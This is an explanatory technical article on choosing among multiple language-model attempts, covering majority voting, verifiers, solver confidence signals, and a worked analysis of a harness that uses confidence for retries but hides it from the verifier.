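# Hiding a model's self-confidence from the verifier that picks among its attempts

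## Picking one answer from several attempts: the parts and the terms

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and usually one is chosen at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the most likely tokens. Because of this randomness, the same model can reason differently on two attempts at the same math problem and reach different answers.

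Developers use this variation by running the model several times on one problem and adding a second step that picks one of the results. This is a form of "test-time scaling", so called because the extra computation goes into using the model rather than training it. The *solver* is the model that produces the results. An *attempt* is one sampled solution, made of a reasoning text and a final answer. The *selector* is whatever picks the final answer from the attempts, whether a formula or another model.

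### Four attempts at one problem

A woman collects 16 eggs a day from her ducks. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she earn a day? The right answer is $18. Suppose a solver makes four attempts and, after each one, gives a number for how likely its answer is to be right.

| Attempt | Reasoning | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 − 3 = 13; 13 × 2 = 26 | $26 | 0.95 |
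| 2 | 16 − 4 = 12; 12 × 2 = 24 | $24 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | $18 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 16 − 3 = 13; 13 × 2 = 26 | $26 | 0.85 |

A *majority vote* returns the most common answer among the attempts, regardless of how they reached it. Here $26 wins with two votes, and it is wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method, also known as self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They illustrated it with a similar egg problem in which two of three sampled solutions reach $18. They reasoned that correct lines of thought, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than faulty ones do, and this is often true. With 40 attempts per problem, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Voting requires answers that can match one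 another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not apply directly to essays or programs.

Attempt 3 was right, though, so a better selector could have returned it. *Oracle accuracy* is the share of problems, like this one, for which at least one attempt is right. It is also called "pass@k", where k is the number of attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls it "coverage" and shows how much it rises with repeated sampling. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each, while 250 attempts included a working fix for 56%.

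Oracle accuracy is a ceiling for any selector that can only choose among the attempts. If all four attempts at the egg problem had ended in $26, no selector could have returned $18. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, measured the gap between the vote's accuracy and this ceiling for small open-weight models with four attempts per problem. The gap was 6 percentage points on GSM8K, 12 on the harder MATH-500 and 18 on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. A selector can do worse than the vote only on problems where the vote was right and the attempts disagreed.

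More sampling is more likely to widen the gap than to close it. Say the solver reaches the right answer, $18, in a quarter of its attempts and a wrong answer, $26, in half of them. Four independent attempts include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, and twenty include it with probability 99.7%. Over the same range, $26 becomes more likely to win the vote. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, in general, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is correct as attempts accumulate.

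*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) describes an extreme case from a competition problem. Of 200 attempts by Gemini 1.5 Pro, 124 gave the wrong answer, 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601, so the vote returned 1. The same model then checked each attempt and gave the correct solution a score of 0.98, against 0.36 for the popular wrong answer. Checking does not routinely recover the right answer in this way. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared selection methods on coding and tool-use tasks with up to 16 attempts. Voting, two forms of checking by the solver, and GPT-5 as an outside checker all fell short of the oracle figure.

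The ceiling can also overstate a solver's ability. By the same arithmetic as above, blind guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions would reach an oracle accuracy of 68% with four attempts, and no selector could turn those lucky guesses into reliable answers. The ceiling does not apply to a system that writes a new answer after reading the attempts, because that system is not limited to selecting one of them.

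### Kinds of verifier

A *verifier* is a model used as a selector, which judges attempts by reading them. Early verifiers were outcome reward models, which are trained to score whole solutions. To build one, developers collect many attempts, mark each by whether its final answer is right, and train a classifier to score new attempts between 0 and 1. The classifier can be tiny. For use on phones, Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, added one linear layer to the solver, along with a short question about whether the solution is correct, so most of the computation was already done when scoring began.

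A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning and combines the scores, often by taking the lowest. In attempt 1, such a scorer ought to mark down the subtraction, which leaves out the eggs used for baking, even though the multiplication after it is sound. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared step scorers with whole-solution scorers trained under the same conditions, and found little advantage in scoring each step across 14 subject areas. Step scorers handled long attempts badly, especially those that make a mistake and then recover, and the step labels, which another model had supplied, were noisy. The most dependable variant in these tests was a whole-solution scorer that writes a critique and then answers yes or no, and its score is the probability of "yes".

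The remaining kind of verifier needs no training. A developer gives a general-purpose language model instructions, the problem and the attempts, and asks for a verdict. Zhao and colleagues had the model check each attempt separately, many times, and then compare the close contenders in pairs. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, showed the model two attempts side by side and asked it to score each on a 20-point scale. Agrawal and colleagues gave the model one solution for each distinct answer, all in a single call. Zhao and colleagues point out that comparing attempts helps because an error is likely where they differ. Attempts 1 and 3 above differ at one subtraction, so a verifier that sees both can check that step.

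V, Rathee and Anand (2025) reported in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that prompted models were often worse at judging reasoning than models trained to do it. Prompting is still the easiest way to make a verifier, but it is also where the choice of input matters most, because any text in the prompt can affect the verdict. The verifier may be the same model as the solver or a different one.

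### Kinds of self-confidence

*Self-confidence* is any signal from the solver about how likely its own attempt is to be right. *Stated confidence* is the part that the solver gives in words or as a number.

The solver can state its confidence as a number before it starts. This takes little computation, and the number can help decide whether a problem deserves more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained models to give it in about ten tokens. But the number applies to the problem rather than to any particular solution. If the solver gives it once, all four egg attempts carry the same value, and a selector cannot use it to rank them.

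A confidence number stated after solving applies to one particular attempt. Usually, once the solver has finished, a further message asks it for only the probability that its answer is correct. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared confidence stated before and after solving on factual, logical and mathematical questions, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the models. The later number was a better guide to whether the answer was correct in nearly all settings. The gains were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics.

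Other signals do not depend on what the solver states. *Token probabilities* are the probabilities the model assigned to each token as it wrote. To score an attempt, developers usually multiply the probabilities of its tokens and correct for length by taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 give a product of 0.405 and a score of 0.74. The score measures how expected the text was, not whether it is true. Wang and colleagues found that different attempts at the same problem had very similar length-corrected scores.

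*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure called P(True). The model sees its own proposed answer and is asked whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "true". A common version divides this by the combined probability of the two words, so if "true" gets 0.6 and "false" gets 0.2, the score is 0.75. The model doesn't need to write the number, and may be unable to report it accurately if asked.

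A *probe* is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that developers train to predict whether an answer is correct. Its input is the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Building a probe requires access to those activations, which companies selling a model through an online interface generally do not provide.

Confidence also shows in a solution's wording. A solver may write "clearly" or "I am not sure about this step" without being asked for a confidence score. Such phrases can make an answer seem more or less reliable than it is. Bondarenko and colleagues reprint a solution to a short algebra exercise in which the model finds the right answer, 8000, almost at once, then keeps announcing new checks and fresh starts until it has used 3,118 tokens. A reader who trusted these signs of hesitation would doubt a correct answer.

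These signals overlap but are not interchangeable. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced how a stated confidence number arises inside a model and found that it draws on information beyond the token probabilities. The number seemed to reflect an evaluation of the answer more than how fluently the model had produced the text.

### The verifier's own confidence

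A verifier also has a confidence, which is distinct from the solver's. In the egg problem, the solver gave attempt 1 a confidence of 0.95. A verifier that detects the missing baking eggs might give the same attempt 3 points out of 20 and be nearly certain of that score. The solver's 0.95 is a possible input to the verifier, while the score of 3 and the verifier's certainty about it are outputs.

Kwok and colleagues average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the verifier assigns to each, whereas an ordinary prompted judge reports only the likeliest score. Suppose the verifier gives one attempt a 60% chance of deserving 15 and a 40% chance of 16, and another a 90% chance of 15 and a 10% chance of 14. The likeliest score is 15 for both, so an ordinary judge would call a tie, but the averages are 15.4 and 14.9, so this method picks the first attempt. Such ties made up 27% of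 an ordinary judge's comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Hiding the solver's confidence from the verifier doesn't remove any information this method needs.

Self-confidence is harder to distinguish from a verifier's score when the same model is both solver and verifier. P(True) and the "yes" probability of a critique-writing verifier use the same formula, and in this case they may also come from nearly the same prompt. A score counts as self-confidence if the solver attaches it to its attempt before selection, and as a verifier's score if it comes from the selection step's own reading of the attempt.

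### Three ways to measure a signal

*Calibration error* is the gap between a solver's confidence and how often it is right. If a solver outputs a confidence of 0.9 for each of 100 attempts and 70 are right, the error is 0.20. When the confidence values vary, the usual method sorts the attempts into bins by confidence, computes the gap in each bin and averages the gaps.

*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks right attempts above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right attempt has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the egg table, the right attempt, at 0.90, outranks two of the three wrong ones, which gives 0.67. Published figures usually pool attempts from many different problems. A selector has the narrower task of ranking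 attempts at the same problem, called within-problem discrimination, and a high pooled AUROC does not guarantee that it will do this well.

A signal can do well on one of these measures and fail on the other. A solver that states a confidence of 0.7 every time and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its stated confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help in choosing among attempts. Probes do better than stated numbers on AUROC, the ranking measure. In Kale's tests on open-source models, the best probe after solving had a higher AUROC than the stated number by 0.07 in mathematics, 0.10 on factual questions and 0.15 in logic.

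The *likelihood ratio* is the rate at which a piece of evidence appears among right attempts divided by the rate among wrong ones. If 80 of 100 right attempts and 40 of 100 wrong ones have a confidence of at least 0.9, the ratio is 2. Multiplying an attempt's odds of being right by this ratio gives the updated odds. An attempt with odds of 1 to 3 (a 25% chance) moves to 2 to 3 (40%).

Agrawal and colleagues use the likelihood ratio to decide when a verdict should overturn a vote. The ratio for the evidence favoring the less popular answer must exceed the majority answer's odds divided by the less popular answer's odds. Suppose that, for a given solver, answers with two votes out of four are right 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). Replacing $26 with $18 then requires a ratio above 6. High stated confidence, with a ratio of 2,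 would not be enough, but a careful reading of the subtraction might be.

### What the verifier could read

For each attempt, a developer could give the verifier the reasoning, the answer, the number of other attempts that agree, the confidence stated before and after solving, any reasons given for that confidence, and scores computed from token probabilities, P(True) or a probe. Existing systems leave out some of this. Agrawal and colleagues withhold the vote counts and tell the verifier that repetition is not evidence. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) collect confidence before and after solving but pass only the reasoning and the answers to the verifier.

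Showing the verifier the solver's confidence makes sense if it adds information that the verifier would not get from the reasoning, and if the verifier gives it no more weight than its likelihood ratio supports. Both conditions can fail. A solver that overlooked the baking eggs may be confident because it overlooked them, and in the table above, a wrong attempt has the highest confidence. The designer therefore has to decide for each of these signals whether to include it in the verifier's input.

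## A worked case: a system that uses confidence to retry and hides it from the verifier

In May 2026, Cao and colleagues built their verifier into a larger system they call a metacognitive harness. A harness is the code that controls which prompts a model receives, what carries over from one prompt to the next, and when to finish. This one uses the solver's stated confidence to decide whether to make another attempt, but hides that confidence from the verifier that picks the answer. The solver is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, used without further training.

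The design comes from a 1990 psychological account by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens of how people search their memories. In it, a quick feeling of knowing determines whether a person searches, and a later judgment about the candidate answer determines whether they give it or keep looking. Cao and colleagues ask the model for a counterpart to each.

### The five stages

First, the solver reads the problem and gives a number from 0 to 1 for its gut feeling that it knows the answer. The prompt forbids any calculation. The solver also gives a short reason, such as unfamiliar notation.

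In the second stage, the solver gets this number and reason back with the problem, then writes its reasoning and answer. In the third, it rates that answer from 0 (a pure guess) to 1 (certain) and again gives a reason. Both stages happen in one model call, with the answer before the rating. Cao and colleagues ask for a reason specific to the attempt so that the solver doesn't fall back on a default rating such as 0.8.

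The fourth stage is the decision to stop or retry. A small classifier uses the confidence before and after solving to compute a probability that the attempt is right. If the probability is high enough (0.7 in the ablation tests), the harness stops. Otherwise the solver tries again, up to a total of four attempts. The retry prompt lists each earlier answer with its confidence and the reason for that confidence, along with a request for a different method that deals with the stated concerns. It leaves out the earlier reasoning so that the solver does not repeat a faulty derivation.

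If there is only one attempt, its answer is final. Otherwise, in the fifth stage, a model acts as the verifier in a fresh conversation. It reads the problem and then the reasoning and answer from each attempt, with the attempts in random order and without their confidence numbers or the reasons for those numbers. It must return the index of one attempt and a brief justification, and the harness copies that attempt's answer word for word.

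| Stage | What the model sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confidence before solving | Problem | Score, reason, topic |
| 2. Solving | Problem, first score and its reason | Reasoning, answer |
| 3. Confidence after solving | The same, plus its own reasoning and answer | Score, reason |
| 4. Retry, if the classifier calls for one | Problem, first score and its reason, earlier answers with their scores and reasons | New reasoning, answer, score and reason |
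| 5. Verification | Problem, shuffled pairs of reasoning and answer | Index of one attempt, justification |

Cao and colleagues make the verifier choose an attempt by its index because a model allowed to write its own answer tended to solve the problem again, and often produced a wrong answer that was in none of the attempts.

In a worked example, Cao and colleagues mention that the harness first checks whether the answers agree as text, and that it handles programming tasks separately. The verifier reads the attempts only when neither route applies, so some of the harness's results do not depend on what the verifier was shown.

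### The argument for withholding the scores

Cao and colleagues base their argument on how much confidence after solving varies. Its standard deviation was 0.270 across different problems, but the median standard deviation across attempts at the same problem was only 0.048. A solver might give its attempts at one problem 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and its attempts at a harder one 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. Confidence is therefore a good guide to which problem is harder, which a system needs to know when deciding whether to retry, but a poor guide to which attempt to prefer. Cao and colleagues conclude that confidence should control retries and that the verifier should rely on the reasoning and answers.

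They also state that the solver's confidence follows surface features of an attempt, such as length and fluency, more than its correctness. If the verifier saw the confidence score, the same features could mislead it twice, once through the text and once through the score. They offer this as a reason for the design, not as a measured result.

A small spread does not prove poor ranking, because a right attempt could outscore a wrong one by 0.02 every time. The harness may also make the spread smaller than it would be among independent attempts. All attempts at a problem start from the same confidence before solving, and each retry prompt shows the earlier scores, which could pull the next score toward them. The harness also makes a second attempt only when the classifier does not accept the first, so problems on which the solver was confident and stopped after one attempt have no second score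 to compare.

### Confidence as a signal for stopping

Before running the harness, Cao and colleagues tested nine models on 100 questions kept separate from the benchmarks. Confidence before solving, confidence after solving, and the classifier's combination of the two each had to have an AUROC of at least 0.60 and a calibration error of at most 0.15. Only Sonnet 4.6 met all six requirements, so they used it as the solver. They have therefore run the full harness only on the model whose confidence looked most suitable for it.

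Most of the other models could rank their answers but gave numbers far from their actual success rates. The open-weight model GPT-OSS had an AUROC of 0.87 for confidence after solving but a calibration error of 0.41, so a fixed cutoff would have stopped at the wrong times. The classifier reduced the error to 0.06. It could help less with Gemma 4, whose confidence before solving had an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance. These figures are pooled, so they help decide when to stop but not which attempt to choose.

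The classifier is a support vector machine, which uses each attempt's two scores to fit a boundary between right and wrong attempts. For each model, Cao and colleagues tried 134 versions and kept the one with the best AUROC on 100 questions held out from fitting. Picking the best of so many versions on so few questions probably makes the winner look better than it is.

Confidence measured after solving can correct an inaccurate initial estimate. On an easy programming exercise, the solver rated its confidence at 0.30 before starting, apparently because it did not recognize the specific problem. It then wrote a short program that covered all four possible inputs, checked it against the examples and raised its confidence to 0.99. The harness stopped after this one attempt, which was correct.

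Retrying improved accuracy when confidence in the first attempt was low or moderate, but not when it was high. In the low-confidence group, accuracy rose from 16% with one attempt to 42% with the harness, and in the middle group it rose from 36% to 55%. In the high-confidence group, where the first answer was usually right, it fell slightly, from 67% to 64%. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit. Replacing smaller models' answers with GPT-5.4's raised accuracy by 46 percentage points on hard problems and 33 points on the hardest, but lowered it by 6 points on the easiest.

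The benefit of the confidence signal over random retries is less clear. In a 100-problem test, Cao and colleagues compared their controller with random retries that used the same average number of attempts. The controller was better at judging when to stop, since the attempts it accepted after one try were right 77% of the time, compared with 43% for random stopping. But final accuracy was only slightly higher, at 47.0% with the controller and 45.7% with random retries.

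Bao and colleagues also found random choice hard to beat. They chose which problems to send to a stronger model based on how stable a weaker model's answer was when they reworded the question. Sending problems at random was the best alternative in three of four settings, and their rule beat the best alternative by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points. In another experiment, a rule used token probabilities and solution length to choose among three reasoning methods. With Qwen3-8B, this rule reached 85.6%, compared with 85.8% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 86.7% for always revising the answer.

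Stated confidence has another weakness as a reason to stop. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that it is more closely tied to whether the model will later stand by its answer or abstain than to whether the answer is right. A harness that stops on high confidence may therefore stop because the solver has settled on an answer, whether or not that answer is right.

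Many other systems stop when attempts agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that stopping at a consensus used 60% fewer samples on average, though agreement was often weak evidence that the answer was right. Such rules usually need several complete attempts before they can stop, which *Learning When to Sample* (2026) identifies as their main drawback. They also count every attempt equally. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead weights each attempt by a confidence score, so an attempt that looks reliable can end sampling sooner.

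Agreement can also be measured from a single attempt, which takes fewer tokens. *Concise-9B* (2026) tested a rule that takes short readouts, of about 48 tokens each, from an attempt the model has already written, and generates more attempts only if the readouts disagree. On 2,310 problems, the rule accepted the first attempt 83% of the time. It solved 1,979 problems, against 1,984 for a rule that starts with two full attempts, and used two thirds as many tokens. The researchers had fixed the test and its margin of 23 problems in advance, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from 12 fewer problems solved to 2 more. This is much firmer evidence about a stopping rule than a 100-problem test can give, although this rule uses agreement rather than stated confidence.

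### Results on 1,859 problems

Cao and colleagues ran the harness on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Some of the questions have faulty wording or wrong reference answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the questions and compared the reference answers with those of several leading models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Wrong reference answers are a problem for research on confidence because they make a justified confident answer look overconfident.

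LiveCodeBench v6 consists of programming problems. R-Bench-V tests reasoning about images with 803 questions on mathematics, physics, counting and games (*RBench-V*, 2025). Over all 1,859 problems, the harness raised accuracy from 48.3% with one attempt to 56.9%. A perfect selector would have reached 62.2% with the same attempts (the oracle accuracy), so the harness achieved 8.6 of the possible 13.9 points of improvement.

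| Method | HLE-Verified | LiveCodeBench v6 | R-Bench-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.0% | 74.3% | 36.1% |
| Self-Refine: the solver criticizes and revises its answer | 53.0% | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| Budget forcing: the solver has to reason for longer | 51.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Four attempts, trained reward model picks | 52.0% | 78.9% | 34.0% |
| Four attempts, language model reads them all | 57.0% | 83.4% | 36.5% |
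| Harness | 60.0% | 84.3% | 41.1% |
| Harness, oracle accuracy | 64.0% | 86.0% | 49.2% |

The strongest competitor overall was a language model that read four parallel attempts and gave a final answer. Its accuracy, weighted by benchmark size, was about 54%. The harness scored higher, using about 2.4 attempts per problem on average. On HLE-Verified, the harness cost $0.98 per question, compared with $2.31 for the competitor.

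Part of this lead comes from retrying with feedback, which found somewhat more right answers than the four parallel attempts did. The parallel attempts had an oracle accuracy of about 60%, two points below the harness's. The rest of the lead comes from how well each system turned right attempts into right final answers. On R-Bench-V, the competitor scored only 36.5%, although its oracle accuracy was 47.3%. That oracle accuracy probably includes some lucky guesses, because 356 of the questions are multiple-choice.

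None of these comparisons tests the effect of hiding confidence. According to Cao and colleagues, the competing language model received the reasoning from the parallel attempts but no confidence scores. Both systems therefore chose without seeing confidence, so the difference between them must have other causes.

### The 100-problem ablation

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what it contributes. Cao and colleagues ran theirs on 100 problems drawn at random from the benchmarks. A single attempt solved 44.0% of them, and four attempts had an oracle accuracy of 53.0%, so a selector could solve at most nine more problems than a single attempt did.

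| Variant | Accuracy | 95% interval | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47.0% | 37–57% | 2.58 |
| Random retries, same average number | 45.7% | 43–48% | 2.58 |
| Without confidence before solving | 45.0% | 35–55% | 2.83 |
| Without confidence after solving | 42.0% | 33–52% | 3.06 |
| Fixed formula instead of the classifier | 42.0% | 32–52% | 2.40 |
| Retries see all earlier reasoning | 40.0% | 31–50% | 3.09 |
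| Four attempts, highest confidence after solving wins | 44.0% | 35–54% | 4.00 |
| Four attempts, last one wins | 40.0% | 31–50% | 4.00 |

The row that comes closest to testing whether to hide confidence is the one where the attempt with the highest confidence wins. It did no better than a single attempt and three points worse than the full system. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule relies too heavily on one self-reported score. That may be right, but the rule has no verifier. A designer deciding whether to show the scores needs to know how a verifier performs when it sees them alongside the attempts, and no row in the table tests that.

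The differences are also small for a sample of this size. The full system and the highest-confidence rule are three problems apart. Even if those were the only problems on which they differed, and the full system won all three, coin flips would give all three to one side or the other a quarter of the time. Cao and colleagues give an interval for each variant but not for the differences between variants. Because all variants faced the same problems, comparing them problem by problem could be more precise than checking whether their intervals overlap.

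The two methods also chose from different sets of attempts. The full system often stopped early and averaged 2.58 attempts, while the highest-confidence rule always chose from four. Forced retries can do harm. Taking the last of four attempts gave 40.0%, four points less than taking the first, and the retry prompt asks for a different method even if the first one worked. The full system avoids some of these retries by stopping early, so part of its three-point lead could come from the classifier rather than the verifier. A fairer test would give every selector the same attempts at the same problems. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) compares selection by running code with selection by a model's written judgment this way, and reports how many answers each method fixed and how many it spoiled.

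Finally, the attempts are not independent samples, because each retry builds on the earlier answers, scores and reasons. This makes agreement between them hard to interpret. Two different methods that reach the same answer may be better evidence than one method repeated, but the solver already had the first answer when it produced the second. The harness's results therefore may not carry over to the more common arrangement, in which a solver makes all its attempts separately and in parallel.

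### Four answers about a Ming general

One of Cao and colleagues' examples is a question from Humanity's Last Exam about the present-day Vietnamese province where Mu Sheng, a general of China's Ming dynasty, suffered his first major defeat. The reference answer is Nam Dinh. The solver's confidence was 0.30 before solving and 0.18 after its first attempt, and the harness used all four attempts.

In its first attempt, the model placed the defeat in the 1420s, during a later uprising, and answered Nghe An. In the second, it identified an earlier battle, at Bo Co in 1408, and answered Nam Dinh. In the third, it chose the same battle but located it by the mouth of the Day River, in Ninh Binh. In the fourth, it noted that the previous three attempts disagreed, tried another branch of the Red River delta and answered Thai Binh. A majority vote would have been a four-way tie, and taking the last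 attempt would have given a wrong answer. The verifier read all four and chose the second.

This is a good example of low confidence leading to a useful retry, and of a verifier finding one right attempt among three wrong ones. It doesn't show that hiding the scores helped. Cao and colleagues do not report each later attempt's confidence score, so we can't tell whether the right one had the highest. They also did not rerun the verifier with the scores visible.

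Removing the scores does not remove everything the solver learned from earlier rounds. The fourth attempt's reasoning still mentions the disagreement, so even if the attempts are shuffled, the verifier could infer that this one came last and that the solver had been unsure.

### Newer models

Cao and colleagues reported that the harness beat the top entry on each benchmark's public leaderboard as of April 2026. Those rankings are out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) announced a successor to Sonnet 4.6 on June 30, with substantial improvements in reasoning and coding. Three months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reported a score of 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Sonnet 5 had scored 10.3%. On the original Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% with a single answer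 per question. That figure covers 2,158 text-only questions, including some that Zhai and colleagues found faulty, so it can't be compared directly with the harness's 60.0%.

The gain over a single attempt from the same solver does not depend on any leaderboard, but it may change with a new solver. A stronger model gets more problems right the first time, which leaves fewer for retries to fix. Its confidence may also behave differently. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven models on additional facts and then asked them whether they could answer questions. All seven answered more questions correctly after the training, but in six of them the AUROC of this self-assessment fell. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B, it dropped from 0.74 to 0.52, almost to chance. A classifier fitted to Sonnet 4.6's confidence could therefore stop a newer model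 at the wrong time. The 0.048 spread within problems was also measured on Sonnet 4.6, so a developer who changes the solver would have to refit the classifier and remeasure the spread before relying on either.

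## Measure whether confidence separates right from wrong attempts at the same problem

Within-problem discrimination directly measures whether confidence can pick the right attempt, while the spread of scores within a problem is only an indirect guide. Calibration error and pooled AUROC cannot replace within-problem discrimination, because both can look excellent even when confidence contains no information about which attempt to choose.

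### Calibrated but useless for selection

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary solver that gets easy problems right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. It gives every attempt at an easy problem a confidence of 0.95 and every attempt at a hard one 0.05. Suppose half the problems are easy, and the solver makes 100 attempts at each kind.

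| Problems | Right attempts | Wrong attempts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Hard | 5 | 95 | 0.05 |

The calibration error is zero, since confidence equals the success rate in both rows. The pooled AUROC compares each of the 100 right attempts with each of the 100 wrong ones. In 95 × 95 = 9,025 of these 10,000 pairs, the right attempt belongs to an easy problem and the wrong one to a hard problem, so the right one has the higher confidence. In 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, the reverse is true. The remaining 950 pairs are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (9,025 + 475) / 10,000 = 0.95.

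But all attempts at any one problem have the same confidence, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.5 and a selector that relies on confidence can only pick at random.

Real data show the same effect in a milder form. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. One of their scores is the logit gap, which is the difference between the logits of the most likely and twentieth most likely next tokens, averaged over the attempt. Its pooled AUROC was 0.799, but it ranked the right attempt higher in only 58.3% of pairs from the same problem, compared with 80.1% of pairs from different problems. Pairs from the same problem hardly affect the pooled figure because they make up about 1% of all pairs.

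Part of this gap comes from problems that a model always or never solves, which are easy to tell apart. When Zhou and colleagues kept only problems with both right and wrong attempts, the logit gap's ability to rank problems by difficulty fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Its ability to rank attempts at the same problem, which is what a selector needs, was 0.615, and the interval for the difference from 0.666 included zero. The logit gap may therefore not be much worse at ranking attempts than at ranking these problems.

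### The formula

Suppose a problem has *r* right attempts and *w* wrong ones, which makes *r* × *w* pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. Let *h* be the number of pairs in which the right attempt has the higher score, and *t* the number of ties. Within-problem discrimination for that problem is

D = (h + t/2) / (r × w)

For the egg problem, this gives the same 0.67 as before. If the solver had given attempt 1 a confidence of 0.90 instead of 0.95, that attempt would tie with the right one, and D would be 2.5/3, or 0.83.

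Ties count half because a selector that faces a tie has to guess. The formula that Taubenfeld and colleagues print gives ties no credit. Under it, the solver in the easy/hard example would score 0, the same as a solver that ranked every pair backwards. They probably counted ties as half in practice, because they treat 50% as the chance level and report 52.2% for a confidence score that can only be 0 or 1. If ties earned nothing, 52.2% would mean that the right attempt got a 1 and the wrong one a 0 in most pairs, a much stronger signal than their other results suggest.

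D can be averaged over problems, so each problem counts once, or the wins and half-ties from all problems can be added up and divided by the total number of pairs. The second method gives more weight to evenly split problems. With 30 attempts, a problem with 15 right and 15 wrong has 225 pairs, while a problem with one right attempt has 29. Taubenfeld and colleagues weight by pairs, and Zhou and colleagues report both. For the model Gemma 4-26B, the logit gap scored 0.568 when each problem counted once and 0.498 when each pair counted once. Counting each problem once fits the selector's task better, since the selector returns one answer per problem.

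A selector's accuracy can differ from D because it also depends on how many right and wrong attempts there are. With one right and one wrong attempt, a D of 0.65 means the right attempt scores higher 65% of the time. With one right attempt and nine wrong ones, the right one must beat all nine. If the scores of right and wrong attempts follow bell curves of equal width, a D of 0.65 would put the right attempt first only about 21% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice.

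Selection accuracy is a poor substitute for D also because it can be low even when D is high. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which four attempts share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while one right attempt scores 2. The score ranks the right attempt above every wrong one, but the wrong answer wins a confidence-weighted vote by 4 to 2.

### Four sources of confidence compared

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four confidence methods on the same attempts. They used nine open-weight models with 2 billion to 123 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems, with 30 attempts per problem. In two methods, the model rates its confidence after answering, as 0 or 1 in one and from 0 to 100 in the other. The third is the length-corrected probability of the whole attempt. The fourth is P(True), measured here as the probability the model assigns to "1"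 when rating its answer 0 or 1.

| Method | Calibration error | Within-problem discrimination | Attempts saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the attempt | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The last column compares a confidence-weighted vote over 10 attempts with a plain majority vote of equal accuracy. With P(True) as the confidence score, the plain vote needed 18.6 attempts on average to match the weighted vote, so weighting reduced the number of attempts by 46%. The calibration errors were measured after a one-parameter rescaling of each method's scores.

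The method with the lowest calibration error was the least useful for selection. Its score took only two values, so it had to match the success rate at only two points, but it left most pairs of attempts tied. Ranking the four methods by discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by savings. With only four methods, two unrelated rankings would match one time in 24. But there is also a direct reason for the match, since a weighted vote can improve on a plain one only if right attempts tend to get more weight than wrong attempts at the same problem.

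The averages hide large differences between solvers. With P(True), discrimination ranged from 53.5% for Qwen2.5-72B on a set of varied reasoning tasks to 81.4% for a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K. Larger models were not reliably better. The 123-billion-parameter Mistral model discriminated less well than the 22-billion one on all four datasets. A developer can't assume one solver's figure will hold for another, even within the same model family.

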